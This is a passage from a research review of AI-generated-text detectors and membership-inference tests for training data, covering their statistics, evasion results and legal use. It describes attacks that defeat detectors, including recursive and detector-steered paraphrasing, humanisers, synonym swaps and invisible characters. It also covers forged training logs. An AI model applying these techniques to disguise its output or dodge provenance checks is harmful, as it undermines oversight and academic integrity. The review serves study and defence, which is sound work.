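The mathematics is simple and undisputed, but there is disagreement about how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as models improve, and in two experiments they found that larger models came closer to their training text. One experiment used artificial three-token sequences, and the other compared four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, which companies train to answer helpfully in a certain style rather than to imitate the whole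 range of human writing.

The bound also implies that a high AUROC requires a large TV. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram on six genres and four chatbots. The lowest AUROC for any combination of genre and chatbot was 0.9979, which implies a TV of at least 0.93, ignoring sampling error. Chatbots answering an ordinary prompt evidently still write very differently from people.

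However, a motivated adversary does not have to submit what the chatbot wrote. The relevant distance is then between human text and whatever the adversary submits, and the adversary can work to reduce it. Sadasivan and colleagues mention the possibility of training a model to imitate a particular group of writers.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied the following month that a detector can judge from more than one text. If it has n independent samples from one source, the bound applies to the distance between collections of n texts. That distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, if human and machine text differ at all.

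Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's posts end with a question, that 40% of people's posts do, and that they differ in no other way. The total variation distance between their posts is then 0.2, and a single post is almost useless as evidence. But in 100 posts, a chatbot would end about 60 with a question and a person about 40. A detector that flags accounts with at least 52 such posts would catch about 96% of chatbots at a 1% false-alarm rate.

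In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing reduced the performance of OpenAI's older RoBERTa detector by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer texts. Their theorem shows that the number of samples required grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. An adversary who halves that distance by imitating people more closely therefore forces the investigator to collect four times as much text.

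Few real cases meet the theorem's conditions. A social-media account with thousands of posts, Chakraborty and colleagues' main example, comes closest, but its operator can mix human and machine posts. Posts on one topic also repeat some evidence, and when samples depend on each other, a second version of the theorem requires more of them. A teacher usually has one essay, whose sentences share a subject and a plan. A longer essay helps, but much less than the same number of words from unrelated texts would.

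The theorem also describes the best possible detector, which uses the exact probability that each text came from a person or a machine. A real detector only approximates these probabilities, and adding more text does not average out a consistent error. If a student's normal style resembles text the detector associates with chatbots, ten essays will get ten similar scores, and pooling them would make a false accusation look more certain.

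### Rewording the text

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked detectors with recursive paraphrasing, in which one model rewords another's text and then rewords the result, up to five times. In one test, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters paraphrased news text written by one with 13 billion. With every detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate for the best version of DetectGPT fell from 61% to 20% after one round and 6% after five. For a simple test of the text's average probability, it fell from 99% to 65% and then 48%. Detection rates fell less for trained classifiers, from 65% to 52% for OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector and from 46% to 42% for one called MAGE. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that these classifiers had an advantage because their training data may have included some of the human articles in the test.

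Paid reviewers rated five rounds of paraphrases of 20 passages written by a language model. They gave 70% of the paraphrases by DIPPER, a separate model built for paraphrasing, a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content, and 89% a 4 or 5 for grammar or quality. An attacker would therefore have to repair some of the paraphrases by hand.

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't depend on style. A company stores everything its chatbot writes, then checks a suspect text by searching the store for one with the same meaning. This worked after one paraphrase, but accuracy fell below about 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing. The defence also made it easy to frame somebody. A teacher could ask the chatbot to paraphrase an innocent student's essay, which would put a matching text in the store and cause the detector to flag the original. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this worked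 every time.

Newer detectors hold up better against ordinary paraphrasing. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) therefore uses a detector to guide the paraphrasing. A Llama 3 model rewrites the text one token at a time, proposing up to 50 likely tokens at each step. A freely available detector scores the text so far with each candidate added, and the program keeps the token that makes the text look most human to the detector. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate when the larger RoBERTa detector guided the paraphrasing.

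| Detector | Unaltered machine text | Plain paraphrase | Steered paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (trained) | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% |
| GLTR (predictability) | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa, large (trained) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| RADAR (trained) | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% |

Steered paraphrasing cut detection by an average of 88% of its starting value across eight detectors, including two for watermarks, compared with 30% for plain paraphrasing. Several detectors caught little to begin with, so the average makes the attack look more effective than some of the individual results do. GPT-4o rated the quality of 87% of the steered paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5, but no human reviewers checked them.

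Plain paraphrasing slightly raised the detection rates of RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, apparently because it made the text more predictable. The original machine texts had an average perplexity of 14.9, close to the human texts' 15.0, probably because many came from older, weaker models. A plain paraphrase by the newer model lowered the average to 9.3. When a detector steered the paraphrasing, the average was between 14.3 and 17.1, depending on the detector.

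The steered text also evaded detectors that were not used in the attack. Cheng and colleagues argue that any detector with few false alarms must have learned roughly what human writing looks like, so text steered to score as more human on one detector will also score as more human on others. The perplexity figures fit this account, though the experiment did not test it separately. The transfer was incomplete, since MAGE still caught 14–29% of texts steered using other detectors, compared with only 4.5% of those steered using MAGE itself. Even so, a company cannot protect its detector just by keeping it private, because an attacker can practise on a free one. None of the eight detectors was a leading commercial product.

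Paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUROC while lowering its detection rate at a strict threshold. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine freely available detectors on text that DIPPER had paraphrased once. AUROC rose for five of them, but all nine caught less machine text at a threshold set for 1% false alarms on unaltered human text. Binoculars' AUROC, for instance, rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while its detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. DIPPER gave the machine texts its own common style, so fewer of them had very low scores, but fewer also scored above the threshold.

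Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered detection more, cutting Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. Models tend to choose probable words, so synonyms are usually less probable and make the text look more human. The two trained classifiers in the comparison lost less because they do not depend on token probabilities in the same way. RADAR, for example, fell from 24% to 16%. Shill and Nandi also report that another team trained a paraphraser by rewarding it for evasion, which reduced the average detection rate to 0.1% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

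*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 detectors on passages about a sentence long. RADAR, the best of them, separated human sentences from plain machine sentences with an AUROC of 0.79, and did equally well after a model had paraphrased the machine sentences three times. This is weak evidence of robustness, because at a 1% false-alarm rate RADAR caught only about 6% of the machine sentences, paraphrased or not. Most of the other detectors were close to guessing even without an attack. All 11 had trouble telling whether a paraphrase began as human or machine text, since a model's rewording leaves traces of the model in either case. On this task, RADAR's AUROC for single sentences fell to 0.63.

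Shportko and Verbitsky ran 201 AI-written texts through a commercial "humaniser", a service that rewords AI text to evade detectors. The F1 score of the detector Binoculars fell from 0.75 to 0.55, and that of a RoBERTa classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.66. A detector that combined both with simple measures of style had the best score before the attack, 0.81, but fell to 0.67. The scores before the attack came from a different and much larger set of texts, so the exact size of the drops is uncertain.

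Some researchers have tried to reverse the paraphrase before testing the text. In *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024), this raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit posts. Shill and Nandi report the opposite in their tests. This defence probably works best when it has trained on paraphrases like the ones it meets, so an adversary has good reason to use different ones.

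### How good the commercial detectors are

The best commercial detectors far outperform the free ones in most of these experiments. University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four chatbots write matching texts. Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It was the only detector that could be set to flag at most 0.5% of human passages without missing much more machine text. According to The Decoder, its error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1%. An old, free RoBERTa detector did worse than guessing on several genres.

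Two later tests compared detectors on human text and on machine text with and without an attempt at evasion. Epoch AI used 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before ChatGPT was released. It asked three 2026 chatbots to imitate each author after reading five samples, and then to write on the same topic from a simple prompt. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of research papers, and its human sample was 306 abstracts from 2013–15. A chatbot rewrote the abstracts or composed new ones from the articles, and a commercial humaniser then reworded the results.

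| Test and detector | False alarms | Misses on newly written AI text | Misses after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% (imitation) |
| Epoch AI: GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% (imitation) |
| Epoch AI: Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% (imitation) |
| Karr and colleagues: Pangram | 0% | 3% | 97–98% (humaniser) |
| Karr and colleagues: GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | 96% (humaniser) |

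Other tests have also found low false-alarm rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of what AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every text from recent models. But these samples are too small to establish a very low rate. Epoch AI's test had no false alarms in 495 passages, which would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% even if the passages were independent, and several came from each author. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or one in 25,000. To confirm that with 95% confidence, an outsider would need to test about 75,000 human essays without a false alarm.

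Imitation worked best in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25% of imitations and 48% of those by Google's Gemini. Scientific prose follows stricter conventions than fiction, which may leave less room for an author's style or a chatbot's habits to show. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" authorship as a miss. Counting it as a detection would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

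The results on humanised text conflict. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's miss rate stayed low after the humaniser StealthGPT had reworded the text, while GPTZero and Originality.ai were vulnerable. A year later, Pangram missed nearly all the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had reworded with a different humaniser. The team did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless to a cheat. But we would expect this difference if a classifier copes with the humanisers it has trained on and fails on others. A low miss rate therefore applies to one version of a detector against one version of an evasion tool, and the maker of either can update it at any time.

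Detectors also disagree more in ordinary use than in these tests. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 it had labelled human-written. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human-written and 10 of the second as AI-written. Nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote the disputed articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

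### Who gets falsely accused

A low average rate of false alarms can hide a high rate for some writers. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors flagged more than 60% of the essays non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English test. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words, which a perplexity test counts as a sign of machine writing. The problem may be much smaller with current commercial detectors, but the tests above give little evidence either way, because Epoch AI chose well-known authors and Karr and colleagues did not test multilingual writers separately.

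Short texts also cause false alarms. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms on full-length text, RADAR flagged 61% of human passages cut to 50 words. Invisible characters can have the same effect. When Shill and Nandi inserted them into human documents, a simple probability test flagged 98% of the documents and Binoculars flagged 62%, at thresholds also set for 1% false alarms. Formatting can introduce such characters without the author's knowledge. Removing them before testing returned the simple test's false-alarm rate to 1%, so a careful company can prevent this error.

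Some false accusations come from how people read a verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram had very low false-alarm rates when researchers counted only essays labelled "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. False-alarm rates also differ between sentences and whole documents. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Turnitin, a detector used by many universities, wrongly flags 4% of human sentences according to its maker, while Pangram quotes a Turnitin rate of 0.51% for whole documents. A highlighted sentence is therefore much weaker evidence than a flagged essay.

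A detector can correctly flag AI-edited text and still lead to an unjust charge of cheating. Karr and colleagues asked a chatbot to improve the prose of existing abstracts and make at least some changes. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. A model had changed the wording, but the ideas belonged to the original authors. Where a university permits such editing, an honest student who uses it runs a greater risk of being accused than a cheat who pays for a good humaniser.

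The same study found that Pangram flagged 15% of unedited abstracts from 2023–25, including 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues warn that text with long and academic words tends to score higher. But Pangram flagged none of the 2013–15 abstracts, including those in theology, so many of the recent flags probably reflect real AI use.

Many universities still run detectors, but Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's in 2023 over concerns about false accusations. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that OpenAI had held back a detection tool partly because it might harm groups such as students who speak English as a second language. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to disclose AI assistance, and the machine-learning conference ICLR required disclosure for its 2026 meeting. Disclosure rules depend on honesty, so there is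 still demand for detectors. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities treat a flag as weak evidence and, before deciding on a penalty, look at drafts and revision histories and ask students to explain their work.

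## Membership inference as evidence about training data

Membership inference looks for signs that a model was trained on a text, whereas AI-text detectors look for signs that a model wrote it. Novelists and newspapers want such evidence for copyright claims. Researchers want to know whether a model was trained on the benchmark questions used to test it, and people who ask a company to delete their data want to check that it did. Developers usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to judge from the model's behaviour.

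### From one score to comparison models

Training a language model on a text raises the probability the model gives to each of the text's tokens, so if a model predicts a text unusually well, the developer may have trained on it. The basic membership inference test measures the model's loss on the text, which falls as these probabilities rise, and flags the text as possible training data if the loss is low.

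However, some texts, such as a standard copyright notice, are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen that particular copy. Some tests try to correct for this using only the suspect model. One compares the model's loss on the text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Another, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, because an unfamiliar text should contain at least a few that the model predicts poorly.

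The stronger test, from Carlini and colleagues, compares the suspect model with models trained with and without the text in question. Suppose the loss on a certain article averages about 3.0 for models trained without it and about 2.8 for models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. A loss of 2.8 is then about 7.4 times as likely for a model that trained on the article as for one that did not. For an easier article, the averages might be 1.5 without it and 1.4 with it, so the investigator has to make the comparison separately for each text.

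### One document in a large language model

Training comparison models takes a lot of compute, and until recently nobody had tried the stronger test on language models at scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did so in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. When each model saw its training data once, as is common for large models, the test's AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with model size, since the best result came from a model with 85 million parameters and the largest model gave 0.553. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

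In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to real training. The Allen Institute for AI has released a one-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 1B, along with its training data and the order in which the data was used. Banaei and colleagues repeated the 50-billion-token stage that follows the model's main training, but inserted some new documents. They matched candidate documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose which of each pair to insert. For comparison, they used the institute's own model, which had been trained on the same data apart from the insertions.

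In 4,832 pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Inserting a document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of these pairs. The test that used the twin model for comparison had an AUROC of 0.767, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% after adjusting for noise in each document's score. Tests without a comparison model detected at most 1.6%.

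Even the 3.8% result is of little use for screening. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms.

Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It caught about 14%, 41% and 79% of papers that appeared two, four and eight times, respectively, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A famous passage copied across many websites should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure one. The results cover only one small model, but the twin is a better comparison model than any real accuser could have.

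### The missing null distribution

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that a better test would not be enough. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the developer had not trained on it. This requires the null distribution, which is the spread of scores from models trained without the text. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can obtain it for a large commercial model.

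They imagine that a developer collects a dataset containing the text x and then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. Let T(f, x) be the score of x under a model f, and let S be the range of scores that the accuser would count as proof. Then

false-alarm rate = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is trained on the data without x.

The text x is fixed, and the probability comes from the random choices made during training. Estimating it would require training the model repeatedly without x. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know what else is in the data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and even one training run would cost too much. A court could in principle order the developer to retrain, but the same court could ask to see the training data instead.

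Researchers usually run the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen and count how many it flags. This measures how often the test flags unseen texts on one model, rather than how often it would flag a particular text x across models trained without x. Suppose that, by chance, half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every model has a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag x half the time, but running it on the other texts would suggest a false-alarm rate of zero. The example is artificial, but an accuser with only one model to examine can't rule out a milder version of it.

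Membership tests remain sound in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can retrain the model. They may also become more useful against open models. Banaei and colleagues found that a model trained on the same data in a different order was almost as good for comparison as the exact twin. An accuser could train such a model only if the developer had published the data and the training recipe, which would leave little to dispute.

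### Comparison texts from the wrong date

The unseen texts should at least resemble the disputed one, but they often do not. Many benchmarks take members (items known to be in the training data) from before a model's cut-off date and non-members from after it. In WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles about events, the members date from before 2017 and the non-members from 2023 or later.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members without consulting any model. On WikiMIA, they looked for the latest date mentioned in each article and guessed that it was a member if that date fell before 2023. This alone detected 52% of members at a 5% false-alarm rate, which was more than the best published membership test. A simple classifier based on word counts did better still. They beat the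 published tests on all eight benchmarks they examined, including these five:

| Benchmark | False-alarm rate | Best published membership test | Test that ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
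| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Some of these datasets were not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt them from the published descriptions. Their results mean that a high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that a test detects training data, though they do not prove that the membership tests were picking up dates or vocabulary. Banaei and colleagues found that the simpler tests performed close to guessing on matched documents, which suggests that much of the earlier success was an artefact.

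One remedy is to compare texts published just before and just after the cut-off, but even texts a month apart can still differ. arXiv papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a marker from a conference template. Zhang and colleagues add that this remedy helps only with texts from just before the cut-off. If the developer collected the source a year earlier, none of the tested texts would be in the training data, even if older texts from the same source were.

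*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) likens inserting documents by coin toss to a randomised trial, and comparing old texts with new ones to comparing patients who chose a treatment with patients who did not. It proposes correcting for measured differences between the groups, as epidemiologists do. The correction works only if the measurements capture every relevant difference and each kind of text had some chance of being in either group. A strict cut-off date makes the second condition hard to meet, because text written afterwards had no chance of inclusion.

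### Accusers who choose the evidence

An accuser can exploit these weaknesses by presenting only the passages that the test flags. A novelist who tests 1,000 passages at a 1% false-alarm rate can expect about ten flags even if the model was not trained on the book. The case looks strong to a judge who sees only those ten passages.

In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) limit the expected share of false identifications in a whole list, accepting that proof about a single item is out of reach. Each disputed item gets a p-value from its rank among known non-members, just as SynthID-Image ranks a new picture among unmarked ones. A standard procedure for multiple tests then sets a stricter cut-off when fewer of the p-values are small. On WikiMIA, with a target of 5%, the share of false identifications was 4.94%.

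The guarantee assumes that the known non-members resemble the disputed items the developer did not use. This holds on WikiMIA, where all the non-members are recent. In a real dispute, the unused items on an author's list would be old, while the known non-members might well be new, in which case the guarantee would not apply. Liu and colleagues' method stops an accuser from picking out lucky results, but it doesn't supply the missing null distribution.

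Accusers may also craft the evidence. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) shows that, in disputes over whether one model is a stolen copy of another, a dishonest accuser can use adversarial examples as evidence against a model that nobody stole. In a dispute over training data, an accuser could submit a passage that the accused model wrote, which the model would predict well. A judge would need proof that the passage was older than the model.

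### Developers who reword their data

Developers can prepare for an accusation before they train. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute in which a prosecutor submits a text and the results of querying the model, and the accused developer may have reworded the text before training on it. The judge cannot see the training data and has to set a score above which the evidence counts as proof. Since copyright protects more than exact wording, Ertan and colleagues argue that useful evidence has to survive rewording that preserves the meaning.

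SAGE, a rewording tool, splits a document into sections and uses a language model to write three versions of each piece of prose, leaving headings, citations and code unchanged. It keeps the version that best combines similar meaning with different wording. It judges meaning by comparing the internal features that each version activates in a separate small model. A harsher variant also discards the document's structure and removes names, numbers and dates.

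Ertan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on original or reworded texts from five sources. They ran eight membership tests using the original wording. The table gives the range of results across the sources when they trained only small matrices added to the model, a common method that needs fewer computing resources.

| Training text | AUROC, average of eight tests | AUROC, best test | Detection rate of that test at 1% false alarms |
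|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| Reworded | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| Reworded without structure or facts | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

Only the best test used a comparison model. When the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead, rewording still reduced detection, but AUROCs were still 0.7 to 0.8. They argue that a judge needs a stable threshold, and that rewording shifts the scores too much for one to exist.

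Rewording would be a much better defence if the model still learned the content of the texts. Ertan and colleagues had a panel of AI judges score answers to 325 questions. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 after training on reworded texts and 49.1 with the harsher variant. Training on the originals raised the score by less than two points, so the questions were a poor measure of what the model had learned from them. The prosecutor in the experiment also could not adapt, for instance by testing several paraphrases of the text and combining the scores, which Ertan and colleagues leave to future work.

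### Forged records are harder than they looked

A developer who did not reword anything can still answer an accusation with a forged training log that replaces the batches containing the disputed item, as Kong and colleagues proposed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, questioned whether a well-informed verifier would accept such a log. They repeated honest training steps on four small models to measure hardware noise, then compared it with the errors in forged steps.

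At standard numerical precision, the noise moved the weights by a distance of at most 10⁻⁶ when the replay used the same processor. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, the forgeries' errors were still about 100 times too large.

Replacing one item in a large batch is easier, because the other items determine most of the update. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some of these forgeries were close to or within the noise. But an item normally appears once in every pass through the data, so the forger has to replace it successfully each time. This is hardest early in training, when the model still predicts the item badly and it has a large effect on the weights.

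The verifier needs an accurate measurement of the replay noise, which depends on the hardware. In one setting, replays on the original processor matched exactly, while replays on a different one were off by about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who calibrated the tolerance on one machine could reject an honest developer who used another. Suliman and colleagues assumed that the log contains the weights after every step. Proof-of-learning logs save them less often, so the verifier has to allow more error.

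Nobody has proved that better forgeries are impossible. Suliman and colleagues show that for simple networks, finding a different batch with exactly the same effect amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. But a usable solution must be valid data, such as pictures whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one is computationally infeasible.

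### Random canaries

Accusers can avoid the problem of the missing null distribution by choosing part of the data at random themselves. Suppose a newspaper makes a list of 1,000 meaningless strings, draws one at random as a canary, and hides it in the code of a web page, where only automated crawlers are likely to read it. The newspaper keeps the other 999 private and later measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000. If the canary has the lowest loss, p = 0.001.

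This calculation does not require retraining. If the developer never trained on the page, the draw had no influence on the model. One of the 1,000 strings will still have the lowest loss, but the newspaper had one chance in 1,000 of drawing it. More generally, the chance that the canary has one of the k lowest losses among N strings is at most k/N. Zhang and colleagues point out that this holds for any fixed model, including one that behaves oddly on a few strings.

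The newspaper has to draw the canary string at random before publication, and the string must carry no information that other people might repeat. A judge would also want to know that the newspaper didn't pick the string after looking at the model. The newspaper could show this by giving a third party a hash of the list and of the chosen string beforehand.

A canary can fail to reveal that a model was trained on a page, because a single appearance may affect the model too little for the string to rank first. A newspaper can compensate by combining weak results from several pages. If it plants ten canaries from ten separate lists, the probability under the null hypothesis that all ten rank in the top half is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. Developers can also strip hidden text and random-looking strings before training, which causes misses but not false alarms. The method cannot help with books and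 articles already published without canaries.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarking texts before publication. A model trained on enough watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the words that the random key favours, and the key again supplies the null distribution. They cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. One newspaper could hardly make up that much of a large model's training data, although it might in a small fine-tuning set.

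### Verbatim extraction

Authors of existing works can try to make the model reproduce them. If a short prompt leads a model to recite several distinctive sentences of an article, coincidence is a poor explanation. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate as roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations,

assuming that the continuations are about equally likely. A model that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, since there is only one obvious continuation. But if each of the next 50 tokens in a news article could plausibly have been either of two words, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations. Even an accuser who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match.

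This is less rigorous than the canary calculation because real continuations are not equally likely and nobody can count them exactly. For long passages, the margin is large enough that this imprecision seldom matters. However, extraction does not identify the source, since a model may have learned a famous paragraph from other websites that quoted it.

Extraction also misses most training data, because models can't reproduce most of it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well their membership test detected it, so the failure of one method is little evidence about whether the other would succeed. A developer who rewords texts before training would defeat extraction too.

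### Dataset inference

An author with many works can ask whether a developer trained on the collection as a whole. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining weak evidence from many texts to answer this. The accuser supplies a suspect set and a held-out set that the developer cannot have used, then uses part of each to learn which combination of membership scores best separates them. A statistical test on the remaining texts shows whether the suspect set scores as more likely training data than the held-out set, by more than chance would explain.

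Adding up evidence works very well under good conditions. Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs they would need for an 80% chance of detecting a collection at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Comparison model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Published model from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |

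These figures depend on the held-out documents being comparable to the documents tested. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into a model's training data, the probability per token rose by about 4% even for papers they had not inserted, and insertion added only about another 2%. When they compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more papers doesn't help, because the difference between the two kinds of text doesn't average out.

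Smaller mismatches can have the same effect. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports frequent false alarms when the suspect and held-out sets were different blog posts, because the posts covered different topics. An author could exploit this by supplying held-out texts unlike the suspect ones.

Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's unpublished drafts as the held-out set. But final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, so a model may predict them better without having seen either. Zhang and colleagues add that publication changes what else is on the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer who removed every excerpt of the books would still train on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The model would predict the published version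 better than one about Leo Osborne, and the test would falsely indicate that the developer had used the books. A hidden canary avoids this problem because nobody discusses it.

A third option is to generate the held-out set. The investigator trains a small model on some of the author's texts and uses it to write new endings for others. Generated endings also differ from real ones, so the investigator trains one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the suspect model's scores, then checks whether adding the scores helps distinguish real endings from generated ones.

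Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tested CoDeC, which checks whether showing a model other examples from a dataset makes its predictions worse, as may happen if it has memorised them. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. In a test with about 2,000 documents per set and well-matched held-out data, the original form of dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, and its four errors were all failures to detect training data. The version with generated data was right in 12, apparently because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. CoDeC labelled everything as training data, so it was right in 16.

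The original method did worse when Zarzecki and colleagues used it to identify which part of a benchmark a developer had used, because slight differences between the training and test questions sometimes caused false positives. It also counts p < 0.1 as a detection, so it would wrongly flag about one innocent developer in ten even with perfect held-out data. A court would presumably want a stricter threshold, which would require more texts.

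### What courts have relied on

Large sums can depend on membership inference evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a suit in which the film company Strike 3 alleges that Meta infringed the copyright in at least 2,396 films, with potential damages of over $350 million. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, whether technical evidence is admissible depends on its reliability, so a test with an unknown false-alarm rate can be challenged as unreliable.

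In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court held that training on books did not infringe copyright. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court relied entirely on documents and Anthropic's admissions about what it had used, without technical analysis of the model. It therefore did not have to decide whether a membership test would be good evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that plaintiffs who rely on a model's behaviour usually present passages extracted from it, as The New York Times did against OpenAI. They find weaker evidence unconvincing, such as ChatGPT's ability to summarise a plaintiff's book, because the model could have learned the plot from Wikipedia.

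### Checking that a developer has deleted data

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of certain data from a trained model, for instance after a request under European privacy law. The exact method is to retrain the model without the data. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed less demanding methods that adjust the existing model, and the results then have to be checked. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of such checks, describes membership tests and tests for confirming that an item is absent. Some of these tests compare the model's answers before and after deletion, so the auditor needs both versions of the model. Others require access to the model's internal workings.

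When a membership test is used to check whether a developer deleted training data, the main danger is a miss rather than a false alarm, which is the main danger in a copyright case. If a test detects 3.8% of training documents, a developer who deleted nothing would still pass about 96% of the time. Passing is therefore almost no evidence of deletion, at least for a document that appeared once. Ordinary further training doesn't remove the trace a document leaves in the model. After Banaei and colleagues put their model through the full process that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained.

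An auditor who works with the developer has better options than an outside accuser. If the model is small enough to retrain, the auditor can train versions without the deleted data and use the variation in their scores as the null distribution. For larger models, the auditor might ask for a training log that omits the deleted item. Suliman and colleagues point out that a forged log would amount to a false claim of exact unlearning, because the developer would not have retrained anything. To check the log, the auditor would have to replay it with a tolerance based on measured hardware noise.

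## Probes that look for deception inside a model

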